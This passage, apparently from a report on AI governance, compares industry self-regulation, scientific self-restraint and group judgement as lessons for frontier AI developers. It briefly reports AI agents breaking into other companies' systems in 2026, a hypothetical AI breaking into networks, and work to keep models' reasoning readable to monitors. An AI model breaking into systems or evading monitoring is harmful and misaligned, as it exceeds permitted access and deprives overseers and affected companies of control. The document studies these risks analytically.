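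The carmakers denied wrongdoing and settled in 1969 without admitting liability, which left the allegations unproven. A grand jury had investigated for 18 months without indicting anyone, according to *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1970). In a later case, states and cities asked Judge Real to make the companies fit pollution controls to cars they had already sold. He refused because antitrust law protects competition, not clean air. But he called the results of the companies' cooperation "less than spectacular" and said that some of them had often used the agreement for selfish ends.

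The settlement tried to keep the useful part of the cooperation. Under the version that survives in the same court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), the companies may do research together but may not agree to delay a device, restrict one another's decisions about when to install it, or withhold their individual views from regulators. A regulator who hears only a joint statement may never learn that one company thinks a stricter standard is possible. TIME reported the government's claim that executives had called it "technologically impossible" to fit new exhaust controls to all 1966 models, but fitted them after outside companies developed similar devices.

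The evidence against the German carmakers is stronger because they admitted taking part in a cartel. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, met regularly to discuss a system that cleans diesel exhaust by injecting a liquid called AdBlue. Between 2009 and 2014 they agreed on the size of AdBlue tanks and how far a car should go between refills. They had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required but avoided competing to do so, according to IAAF's *European Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition* (2021).

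Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million by revealing the cartel. Volkswagen paid about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. This was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on restricting technical development, without price fixing or dividing up markets. The case supports Buterin's point that rewarding people who defect can break up collusion, although the cartel had already lasted more than five years.

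The European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021) also lists eight parts of the carmakers' cooperation that the Commission's competition department saw no reason to investigate further. For example, the companies had standardized the opening through which drivers refill AdBlue, so that any bottle or pump would fit. They had also jointly written minimum quality requirements for parts, which left each company free to demand more. Neither arrangement appeared to make the exhaust system less effective.

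A minimum standard and a maximum can have opposite effects. Suppose three companies would remove 60%, 75% and 90% of a pollutant if they acted alone, for an average of 75%. If they agree that everyone must remove at least 70%, the first company removes more and the average rises to about 78%. If they agree that nobody will remove more than 70%, the other two remove less and the average falls to about 67%. Someone who saw only the 70% figure might take either agreement for an industry safety standard.

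### The chemical industry's promise to improve

American chemical companies started a program called Responsible Care in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's main trade association made joining the program a condition of membership for its roughly 180 companies.

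According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the codes of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program contained more than 100 management practices but didn't require any particular cut in pollution. Companies set their own targets and graded their own progress, without any required outside check. A board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently broke the rules, but it had never expelled one for failing to meet the program's requirements.

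King and Lenox tested whether members nonetheless reduced pollution faster than other companies. They used a federal register of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, matched with data on the size of each plant. Their sample covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were in the program in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals, then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of that size making similar products.

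Companies with higher emissions than expected were more likely to join. After joining, members improved more slowly, relative to similar companies, than non-members did. King and Lenox also found that after the program began, the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points at non-member companies but only about 2 at members. One possible explanation is that the program drew attention to non-members, which pressured them to improve, while membership protected companies from that pressure.

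The evidence that the program slowed its members' improvement is less certain. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap in relative improvement between members and nonmembers was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier. It is safer to conclude only that the study found no sign that the program made members improve faster. The whole industry's emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half during the period, so a company could point to real progress even if the program had not caused it.

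Later research made the program look worse on pollution. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for companies choosing whether to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the program.

The program may have done better on accidents. It prevented an estimated 0.66 to 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year over the same period, depending on the statistical method. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment and can kill its workers, while much of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. Companies may therefore have had more reason to use what they learned from one another about accidents, in which case the program worked best where its members already had a strong interest in safety.

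King and Lenox thought independent inspectors might fix the program's weaknesses. The association made outside certification compulsory from 2005, which let researchers test the idea. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no clear effect on emissions. One possible reason is that a certifier can confirm a company follows the required management practices even if those practices don't reduce pollution much.

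### The nuclear industry after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Within the year, American electricity companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants and raise standards. Its teams include experienced staff from other companies, who can recognize bad habits that a plant's own managers have stopped noticing. They usually visit each plant about every two years, and INPO grades the plant's performance. At a private meeting, chief executives hear how their plants compare with others, so a poor grade embarrasses them in front of people whose opinion they value.

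A poor grade can also cost a company money. The companies jointly own an insurer that covers damage to their plants, and it requires INPO membership and considers the grades when setting premiums. Under federal law, all reactor owners must also contribute if an accident anywhere in the country causes more damage to the public than the plant's own insurance covers. Each company therefore has a financial reason to care how the others run their reactors, besides the fear that another accident would turn the public against nuclear power.

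The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant, backs up INPO. King and Lenox reported that INPO had twice given the NRC its own assessment of a plant. The NRC then did its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. They cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who studied INPO closely and called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO rarely needed the NRC's help because every company knew INPO could ask for it.

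Plants ran far more reliably in the following decades. A typical American reactor shut down automatically about seven times in 1980 and less than once a year by the late 1990s. Reactors produced a little under 60% of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s. Fewer automatic shutdowns put less strain on equipment and give operators fewer chances to make a mistake, although neither figure directly measures the risk of a meltdown.

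These figures can't show how much of the improvement came from INPO. Every company with a reactor joined, so there were no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. Rees considered INPO highly successful. But Responsible Care might also have received credit for the chemical industry's falling emissions if nobody had been able to compare its members with non-members.

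The contrast with Responsible Care still suggests that INPO's inspections mattered because a bad result had consequences. In the chemical industry, certifiers could find a problem, but the association was reluctant to punish its members. Antitrust law also limits how far competitors can punish one another. King and Lenox concluded that an industry may need "informed outsiders" who can both judge a company's performance and impose a penalty.

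Shared losses can strengthen such a system or weaken it. Suppose six companies agree to split the cost of any accident equally, and an accident costs $6 billion. Each company could then lose $1 billion from another's carelessness, so it has good reason to support strict inspections. But each also pays only $1 billion for its own accident instead of $6 billion, so it has less reason to be careful. INPO's grades reduce this problem because a careless company gets a worse grade and pays higher premiums, even if it never has an accident.

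### The Frontier Model Forum and developers' promises

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023 to cooperate on safety, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats from people who might misuse them and capabilities that could cause serious harm. Sharing this information is closer to the research that American carmakers may still do together than to the agreements that got them into trouble, because a company that learns of a danger from a rival remains free to do more about it than the rival does.

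The Forum can pass on a warning, but it can't make its members act on it. It also can't inspect them, fine them or stop a release, and it depends on them for money, as the chemical industry's association did.

Developers' published safety policies look more like Responsible Care. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks setting out which risks they considered intolerable and how they would avoid them. Most of the leading American developers had done so by early 2025. Each company chose its own thresholds and decided whether its models had crossed them, much as chemical companies set their own targets and graded themselves.

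Several companies have since loosened their promises or been slow to keep them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published its safety documentation only weeks later. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, partly because its competitors were not bound by a similar promise.

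OpenAI and Anthropic announced these changes openly, which is more honest than quietly breaking a promise they said they couldn't keep alone. But the changes show that a voluntary promise does little to restrain a company once its rivals give it a reason to abandon that promise.

Outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes the arrangement stronger than Responsible Care was in its first years, as METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report showed. The table compares what backs each system.

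| | Responsible Care before 2005 | INPO | AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The companies themselves | INPO's inspectors and the NRC | Evaluators whom some companies have invited |
| What failure costs | Little | Embarrassment, higher premiums or a shutdown | Mainly bad publicity |
| Who pays for another company's accident | Nobody directly, though all lose public trust | All reactor owners, above a certain amount | Nobody directly, though all may face new rules |

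The US government acted somewhat like the NRC when it held back models from Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026, but it did so case by case and not because an evaluator had reported a failure. If METR could refer serious problems to an agency with the power to stop training, its evaluators would have much more influence, even if they seldom made referrals.

The public also has less information about AI than about chemical plants. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law required every large plant to report its emissions, whether or not its owner had joined. No public register gives comparable figures on dangerous behavior for every AI developer, so a careless company can join the Forum, publish a safety framework and look much the same from outside as a careful one.

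### Where the comparisons break down

Nuclear companies had an unusual advantage over AI developers because they hardly competed with one another. When INPO began, most had a regional monopoly, and state regulators let them recover the cost of safety through electricity bills. A company that closed a reactor for repairs lost money, but its customers couldn't switch to a rival, whereas an AI developer that stops to fix a model may lose customers within weeks.

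A competitor's accident can even help an AI company. After OpenAI's agents broke into other companies in July 2026, a worried customer could have moved to Anthropic or Google. After Three Mile Island, the customers of other electricity companies couldn't switch suppliers, and the accident turned many of them against the whole industry. Although a catastrophe would hurt all AI developers, they don't share the damage from the smaller accidents that could teach them how to prevent one.

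INPO also had proven methods to spread. Engineers understood how reactors worked, and badly run plants could copy well-run ones. Nobody yet knows how to control an AI system much more capable than people, so even the best developer's practices may not be good enough. Inspections would bring other developers up to that standard but would not show whether the standard was safe.

INPO was founded after the accident at Three Mile Island, and Responsible Care after the Bhopal disaster, which killed thousands. Three Mile Island frightened the nuclear industry but left it able to reform itself, and governments and other companies were still able to respond to Bhopal. AI developers can learn the same way from break-ins and other limited accidents, but they can't count on a second chance after losing control of a much more powerful system.

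The carmakers' cases also differ from an AI slowdown in what was delayed. The American companies kept selling cars while they allegedly delayed a device that would have made those cars safer, whereas AI developers that paused together would be delaying the dangerous product itself. The car cases are therefore weak evidence against limits on AI capabilities, but they do give good reason to object if developers agree to run only the same few safety tests, or to say nothing about a better safeguard until everyone is ready to adopt it.

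## Close ties among researchers: restraint, loyalty and dissent

Companies that agree to hold back still depend on the people who do the work, many of whom know one another from studying together, writing papers together or moving between the same companies. These ties can restrain dangerous work without any contract. A researcher who breaks a shared norm risks losing colleagues' respect, and people who know their colleagues well can judge whether the others will hold back too. But loyalty to a group also makes it harder to object to what the group is doing.

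### The physicists who kept fission secret

By early 1939 physicists knew that a neutron could split a uranium atom. If each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms, the result would be a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had feared something like this since 1933. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only with one another. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how Szilard's attempt to arrange this failed in 1939 and how a similar scheme succeeded a year later.

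When Szilard first raised the idea at Columbia University, Enrico Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Fermi thought a chain reaction unlikely and believed that scientists had a moral duty to publish. In March 1939 their experiments showed that splitting uranium released neutrons. Fermi still objected to secrecy, but he accepted the majority's wish and asked the journal *Physical Review* to delay the papers. Szilard's friends then won the support of leading British physicists, Niels Bohr and a group in Washington. Under their plan, physicists would still submit papers to establish who had made each discovery first, but journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts.

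The plan still needed Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris. In February Szilard had written to Joliot that he might later send a cable asking for secrecy. Two days later, Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission work and didn't mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, so the French assumed Szilard had dropped the idea, and they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

When the cable came at the end of March, Joliot's group refused. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and the group feared that others would publish first, which would make it harder to raise money for research on nuclear power. They also found it hard to believe that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact when, as far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia were promoting it. Weart thinks they might have found the pact more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written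 to them. A mistaken news report had also led them to think the Washington group had already announced the same discovery.

On April 22, *Nature* printed the French group's estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons. Scientists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments, and official research on nuclear energy began in both countries. The other groups had been willing to wait, but their restraint was useless once one capable group had published.

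Secrecy took hold in the United States in 1940. Szilard withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor. Columbia then asked Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi had lost his temper when Szilard suggested this, but he complied. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption wrongly, abandoned it and tried to use a much rarer material, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

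In June two physicists at Berkeley published a step towards making plutonium because they hadn't seen its connection to a bomb. Colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist who had just joined the National Academy of Sciences, used one of its committees to propose a voluntary scheme to journal editors. His committee would read papers on fission before publication, circulate the sensitive ones to a few researchers and eventually publish them with their original dates. Within weeks it controlled everything that American physicists published on fission. The editor of *Physical Review* later listed 18 papers awaiting release, including two on the discovery of plutonium (APS News, 2024).

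Breit had several advantages that Szilard had lacked. He wrote on behalf of a respected institution. He didn't have to persuade every laboratory, because nearly all important American physics papers passed through a few editors. He also didn't need Joliot's cooperation, since the war had already stopped French and British scientists from publishing on the subject. Germany was defeating France as his letters went out, and Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit he would have opposed the scheme six months earlier.

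The physicists had agreed to hide their results, but they continued their research. Szilard had persuaded Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt in August 1939, a letter that, according to Physics World, eventually led to the Manhattan Project. Members of the trusted circle kept sharing results with one another, so secrecy slowed Germany much more than it slowed them. Some of them later tried to limit the weapons they had made possible. According to CERN Courier, Szilard and James Franck were prominent among the Chicago scientists who warned policymakers that other countries would be able to build bombs too. By then, the Chicago scientists had largely solved the major problems in their part of the project.

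Ord (2022) cautions against using the history of the atomic bomb as a guide to other technologies, since events might have gone differently a second time. That history does show that researchers can be very disciplined in dealing with outsiders while doing nothing to slow their own work.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In 1974 biologists went further and stopped doing certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining DNA from different organisms. The biochemist Paul Berg had already put on hold his plans to work with DNA from a tumor-causing virus, after a colleague warned that it might get into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. His decision did not restrain others. Two years later, according to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, scientists were requesting material for the same type of experiment, and Berg recalled being "really shocked."

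In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, called on scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment. One type could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. The 11 signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had pioneered the technique and so had the most to lose from a pause. The group admitted acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and asked for an international meeting early the next year to decide what to do.

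Many scientists protested, but they all observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed, though not unanimously, to resume the work under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed guidelines in 1976. For some experiments, researchers had to use weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

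According to the library, scientists followed these rules without a law because they felt a professional obligation, were used to taking guidance from NIH committees, and knew that the NIH funded the vast majority of the research and could withdraw its money. The pause was also easy to accept because it covered a short list of experiments and lasted seven months. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, recalled widespread fears of new plagues and of altering human evolution, but within a few years researchers had found the dangers minimal.

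The claim that everyone complied leaves out secret work. Soviet molecular biologists had agreed to make biological weapons in return for more money for their laboratories, and some of them attended Asilomar, where they "played dumb", according to the South Seattle Emerald (2025). Western scientists could learn only what their Soviet colleagues were willing to tell them, which did not include the weapons work their government was paying for. If recombinant DNA had been as dangerous as people feared, the pause would not have stopped one of the most dangerous programs.

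AI researchers have no equivalent of the NIH. The companies that pay them compete with each other, so a researcher who wants to stop may have to defy an employer instead of following a funder's rules.

### Signing, and stopping only if others do

The employees of rival companies who signed the July 2026 statement asked for help in preparing a slowdown but didn't promise to stop anything themselves. On the day the statement appeared, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduced a list of 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. An engineer who had worried in private could now see that hundreds of colleagues and competitors shared the worry.

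Nearly a quarter of the signatories, 267 people, withheld their names, even though the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI signed openly. Some of the anonymous signatories may have wanted privacy, but others may have doubted that their employers' approval would last.

Two months before the statement, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* (2026) proposed that researchers make a much bigger commitment. Each would promise to "walk away from my work on AI model advancement" for a set number of months, but only if enough employees at every leading company made the same promise. They could take leave, for example, or come to work and refuse to do anything except safety research. A website would show how many people had signed at each company, without naming the companies, and would keep the signatories' names secret until the threshold was reached. The idea came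 partly from the example of biologists who had recently agreed to stop work they had pioneered on "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules.

Suppose that a researcher would lose 4 units in pay and career prospects by stopping, and that a stoppage large enough to slow the race is worth 10 units to that researcher. The table shows the result of each choice.

| | Too few others will stop | The others are one person short | Enough others will stop |
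|---|---|---|---|
| Stop work without a pledge | −4 | 6 | 6 |
| Sign the pledge | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Do neither | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The pledge removes the fear of acting alone. If too few people sign, everyone keeps working and nobody learns who was willing to stop.

It doesn't remove the temptation to leave the sacrifice to others, because a researcher who expects enough colleagues to stop anyway does best by staying at work. With these figures, signing is better than doing neither only if the chance that one's own signature is the last one needed is more than two thirds of the chance that the others will reach the threshold without it. In a group of hundreds, few people would think their own signature that important. Social cohesion can make up for this, since signing is never the worse choice for someone who would lose more than 4 units in respect and friendship by working through a stoppage.

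The threshold would also be hard to reach, because the proposal requires enough signatures at each of the seven companies it names: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. If each company had an independent 80% chance of reaching it, the chance that all seven would is 21%. The July statement gives a rough idea of where the pledge might fail. If the threshold had been 100 people at each company, Meta would have fallen short on the first day, and so would xAI, since all the employers outside the top four had a total of 18 signatories. Those people had signed a mild request that their bosses supported. Leaving out the reluctant companies would make the threshold easier to reach but would let those companies catch up during the stoppage.

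Researchers would also have to prove where they worked without alerting their employers, and the proposal's author doubts that anyone can do this without some risk. If the names leaked early, signatories could lose their jobs before enough others had signed to protect them. Foreign researchers on some visas would then have 60 days to find another sponsor, and researchers in China might face trouble with their government. Only the embarrassment of backing out in public would hold signatories to their promise when the time came.

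One reader of the proposal objected that progress might depend more on computing power than on researchers. The author replied that companies still needed their researchers, but that a walkout might not be able to have a major impact for much longer. A walkout disrupts a company less as AI systems do more of its research, and by June Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's code.

### When loyalty protects the firm

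Employees of an AI company have already used a collective threat to bring back their chief executive. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Three senior researchers resigned almost at once, as The Verge's *Three high-level OpenAI researchers have quit* (2023) reported. One of them, Aleksander Madry, led the company's work on evaluating AI risks. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Altman returned, and most of the directors left.

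The employees had advantages that the conditional pledge lacks. They all worked for one company and could watch the number of signatures rise. Microsoft had offered them jobs, so they would have lost little by carrying out the threat. Anyone who refused to sign would have stood out. Many also had money at stake, because the dismissal had put a planned sale of employees' shares in doubt.

The board never publicly identified a dangerous plan, so this isn't a clear case of loyalty protecting one. Some employees may have signed because they thought the board had acted unfairly or explained itself badly. But OpenAI's board was designed to put the company's mission ahead of its investors' interests, and the letter showed that the board couldn't remove a leader whom the staff supported.

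Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the three directors who lost their seats had focused on AI safety. He said he later saw a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was considered fit to publish. This is one critic's account, and OpenAI didn't respond to it.

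People who object to what their company is doing often leave. In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned as joint leader of an OpenAI safety team and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team, and over the next two years it lost or disbanded two more groups with similar concerns, according to The Next Web. Each departure leaves fewer people inside to object. If 30 of 100 employees are worried about a project and 10 of them quit, the worried share falls from 30% to 22%, and the 20 who stay may be the least willing to complain.

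But someone who leaves can also reach a wider audience. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a researcher resigned from Anthropic with dire warnings about where the technology was heading. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that lawmakers and others outside the field took notice.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator. Wang had coined the term "pacing", and both Wang and OpenAI's head of safety had signed the July statement.

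OpenAI said an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The company has not published specific evidence.

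The three gave their own accounts in public posts and in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company told Korbak verbally, not in writing, that he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he replied. Balesni said he was told that he talked too much to outside safety organizations, and he denied sharing any company secrets. Wang said she was told she was fired for accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had been given that access for recruiting, and the IT department had not removed it when she asked. She said she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

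In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni also denied leaking information to the press about a new type of model that would be harder to monitor. Balesni had been working with other companies on a shared commitment to avoid such models. Researchers can often read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, and any company that gave this up for better performance would put pressure on its rivals to follow. Balesni said board members and senior executives knew about his work, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

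Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and it may have good reasons not to describe those secrets in public. But employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't know how to avoid it, so the dismissals could discourage people from raising concerns even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three. There was an earlier dispute in January 2026, when OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed a plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*.

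In their letter, the three researchers also worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end or narrow its work with METR. NPR reported that OpenAI replied that it was still committed to bringing in outside evaluators. In November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four, including METR. An unnamed research leader had also told staff in a memo that the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

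Both sides appealed to trust but meant different things by it. OpenAI said it needed to trust its staff with confidential information, while the researchers said that safety depends on "high-trust, high-bandwidth" work with outsiders. A commitment among rival companies needs people who talk frankly with those at other companies, as Balesni did, but an employer may see those conversations as leaks.

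### What researchers may say, and to whom

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but a company can build something very dangerous without breaking any law. Contracts can also silence people. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticize it and threatened to cancel shares they had already earned if they refused. Kokotajlo refused. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it.

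A California law in force since January 2026 fills part of the gap. It protects employees responsible for managing severe AI risks when they reasonably believe that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also give these employees a way to report concerns anonymously.

The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities and to people inside the company with the power to act. It doesn't cover a researcher who takes the same concern to METR or to a friend at a rival company, although these may be the people best able to judge it. It also doesn't cover an engineer who notices a danger but has no responsibility for safety. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organizations. A clear written rule would help even if it were strict, because people who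 don't know where the limit is tend to stay well short of it.

### Hostile camps and friendly ones

People worried about AI disagree about how friendly they should be with the people building it. *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* argues that describing two groups as enemies makes them more likely to become enemies, and that groups are more likely to try to destroy each other if they believe they must. One example is a public message in which Eliezer Yudkowsky told the US Secretary of War that the leaders of AI companies would discard him if they could. The author doubts that they would, but thinks such a message can do harm even if the sender believes it.

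Armstrong and colleagues' model supports the concern, since less enmity between developers makes the race safer. But enmity in that model means how bad developers think a rival's victory would be, and they may be right. If friendly talk made a dangerous rival seem harmless, the others might take fewer risks in the race, but they would also do less to stop that rival from winning.

Several readers of the essay thought that avoiding talk of enmity would distort discussion. One said that the relationship between Amodei and Altman goes well beyond ordinary competition. People who plan for cooperation between AI companies often assume that the companies' leaders can work together about as well as other executives. If they can't, and people are too polite to say so, the planners will be left with a plan that won't work. Another reader argued against such talk, saying that researchers who hear themselves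 called evil become less willing to reconsider what they are doing.

Friendliness within one camp can also create hostility between camps. Ngo (2024), who then worked at OpenAI, observed in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* that people in AI safety seek money and influence, try to keep some research secret and favor those who share their concerns for jobs and grants. They may have good reasons, but outsiders can't easily distinguish this from a bid for power. He listed reactions including a movement to speed up open-source AI, and advised the community to put more effort into informing the public and preventing anyone from gaining too much power. A later commenter doubted that this would have helped much, because American politics tends to polarize any issue that becomes prominent.

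Nobody has measured how much hostility or friendliness changes the risk of catastrophe. The case against hostility is mostly theoretical, and the evidence that loyalty discourages criticism comes from events at a single company, which the people involved still dispute.

Critics can be on good terms with a company as long as they can speak without losing too much. METR's evaluators work alongside Anthropic's staff and rely on their cooperation, yet they publicly contradicted the company's risk report. An employee who had reached the same conclusion would have had to weigh speaking out against the risk to their job, friendships and shares in the company.

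## Shared judgement and shared mistakes

A developer that disagrees with the others may be wrong, and if any developer can release a dangerous system on its own, one developer's mistake can harm everyone. This gives each developer a reason to defer to the group. But developers that share evidence, methods and assumptions can all make the same mistake, leaving nobody to notice it.

### Why one optimist can decide for everyone

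Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied situations in which any member of a group can take a step that affects all of them, and every member wants what is best for everyone. In 1859, for example, the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia, expecting them to do little harm. Many others could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of land.

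Suppose five developers can each build the same kind of system, which is in fact unsafe, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. That leaves a 41% chance that at least one of them releases the system, even if none is greedy or careless. For N developers with an error rate of p, the chance is

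1 − (1 − p)^N.

When each developer can act alone, the risk grows with the number of developers, because the most optimistic one determines whether anyone goes ahead (the "unilateralist's curse"). As a group grows, the highest of its independent estimates tends to get further above the truth, even though the average tends to get closer to it.

Deciding together changes the odds. The table assumes that each developer also has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe system dangerous.

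| Who must judge the system safe | Chance of releasing an unsafe system | Chance of holding back a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one developer | 41% | 0.001% |
| One developer, chosen in advance | 10% | 10% |
| A majority | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

The bottom row has the reverse problem, because a single pessimist can block a good system. Bostrom and colleagues count this as part of the curse and compare it to the veto in the United Nations Security Council. When a mistaken release could be catastrophic and a mistaken delay only costs money, it makes sense to require unanimity for a release but not for a slowdown, because the most optimistic developer could block the slowdown.

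A developer can also correct for the curse on its own. Its decision to release matters most when all the others have decided against it, so it should decide as if it knew that they had. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, projects are as likely to be good as bad, and people's estimates of their value have a typical error of 1. Someone deciding alone should go ahead if their estimate is above 0. If two people could each go ahead, each should do so only if their estimate is above 0.54, and with four people the threshold rises to 1. Competitors can each apply this extra caution without an agreement, which avoids the antitrust problem that a joint pause would raise.

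The main objection is that dissenters have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, although most people with access to them presumably thought leaking them would be wrong. If he had deferred to those colleagues, the public would not have learned what the papers revealed. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember dissenters who succeeded better than those who did damage, and that Ellsberg might still have decided to leak the papers if he had imagined a vote that included outsiders.

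A vote among AI developers leaves out the public, which would bear most of the harm, and people who never acquired the means to build AI because they thought it too dangerous. The remaining voters are more optimistic than those who chose not to become developers.

### When everyone's errors are the same

Because the five developers' errors are independent, a majority of them is wrong only 0.9% of the time. If they all rely on one test that misses the danger 10% of the time, both a majority and a unanimous group will be wrong 10% of the time. But if any developer can release the system alone, relying on the same test reduces the risk from 41% to 10%. Shared judgement therefore helps when developers act separately, but hurts when they vote, because they lose the chance to catch one another's errors.

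People can come to the same judgement even if they start with different evidence. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025) describes an experiment in which people guess whether a bag holds more red or more blue marbles. Each person privately draws three marbles, then announces a guess after hearing the earlier guesses. Suppose the first person draws two red and one blue, and says red. The second draws two blue and one red. She knows that the first person saw at least two red marbles, so between them they have seen at least as many red as blue, and she says red too. Anyone later who draws two blue and one red can reason the same way. If the next eight people all draw two blue and one red and reason this way, all ten will have said red, although 19 of the 30 marbles they drew were blue.

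Economists call this an information cascade, and it happens in the example even though nobody is stupid, biased or afraid to speak out. In laboratory experiments, groups have mostly behaved as the theory predicts, although some people followed their own evidence, which gave later participants new information.

AI developers could start a cascade by watching one another's releases. A company with a worrying test result might see a rival release a similar model, decide that its own test was too strict, and release its own model. A third company would then see two releases and mistake them for two independent judgements, though the second company had mostly copied the first. If the companies published their test results, the third could see how much evidence of danger there was.

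### One safety method or five

Developers can also share safety methods, and a flaw in a shared method can cause a correlated failure, in which several systems fail together. Suppose five developers each use a different safety method, and each method has an independent 10% chance of failing. There is a 41% chance that at least one fails, but only a 1 in 100,000 chance that all five do. If all five developers use the same method, both chances are 10%.

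The safer arrangement depends on whether other developers can contain one developer's failure. If an AI system broke into computer networks, other developers could use their own working systems to find it and help shut it down. They could do much less about an engineered virus that had already spread around the world.

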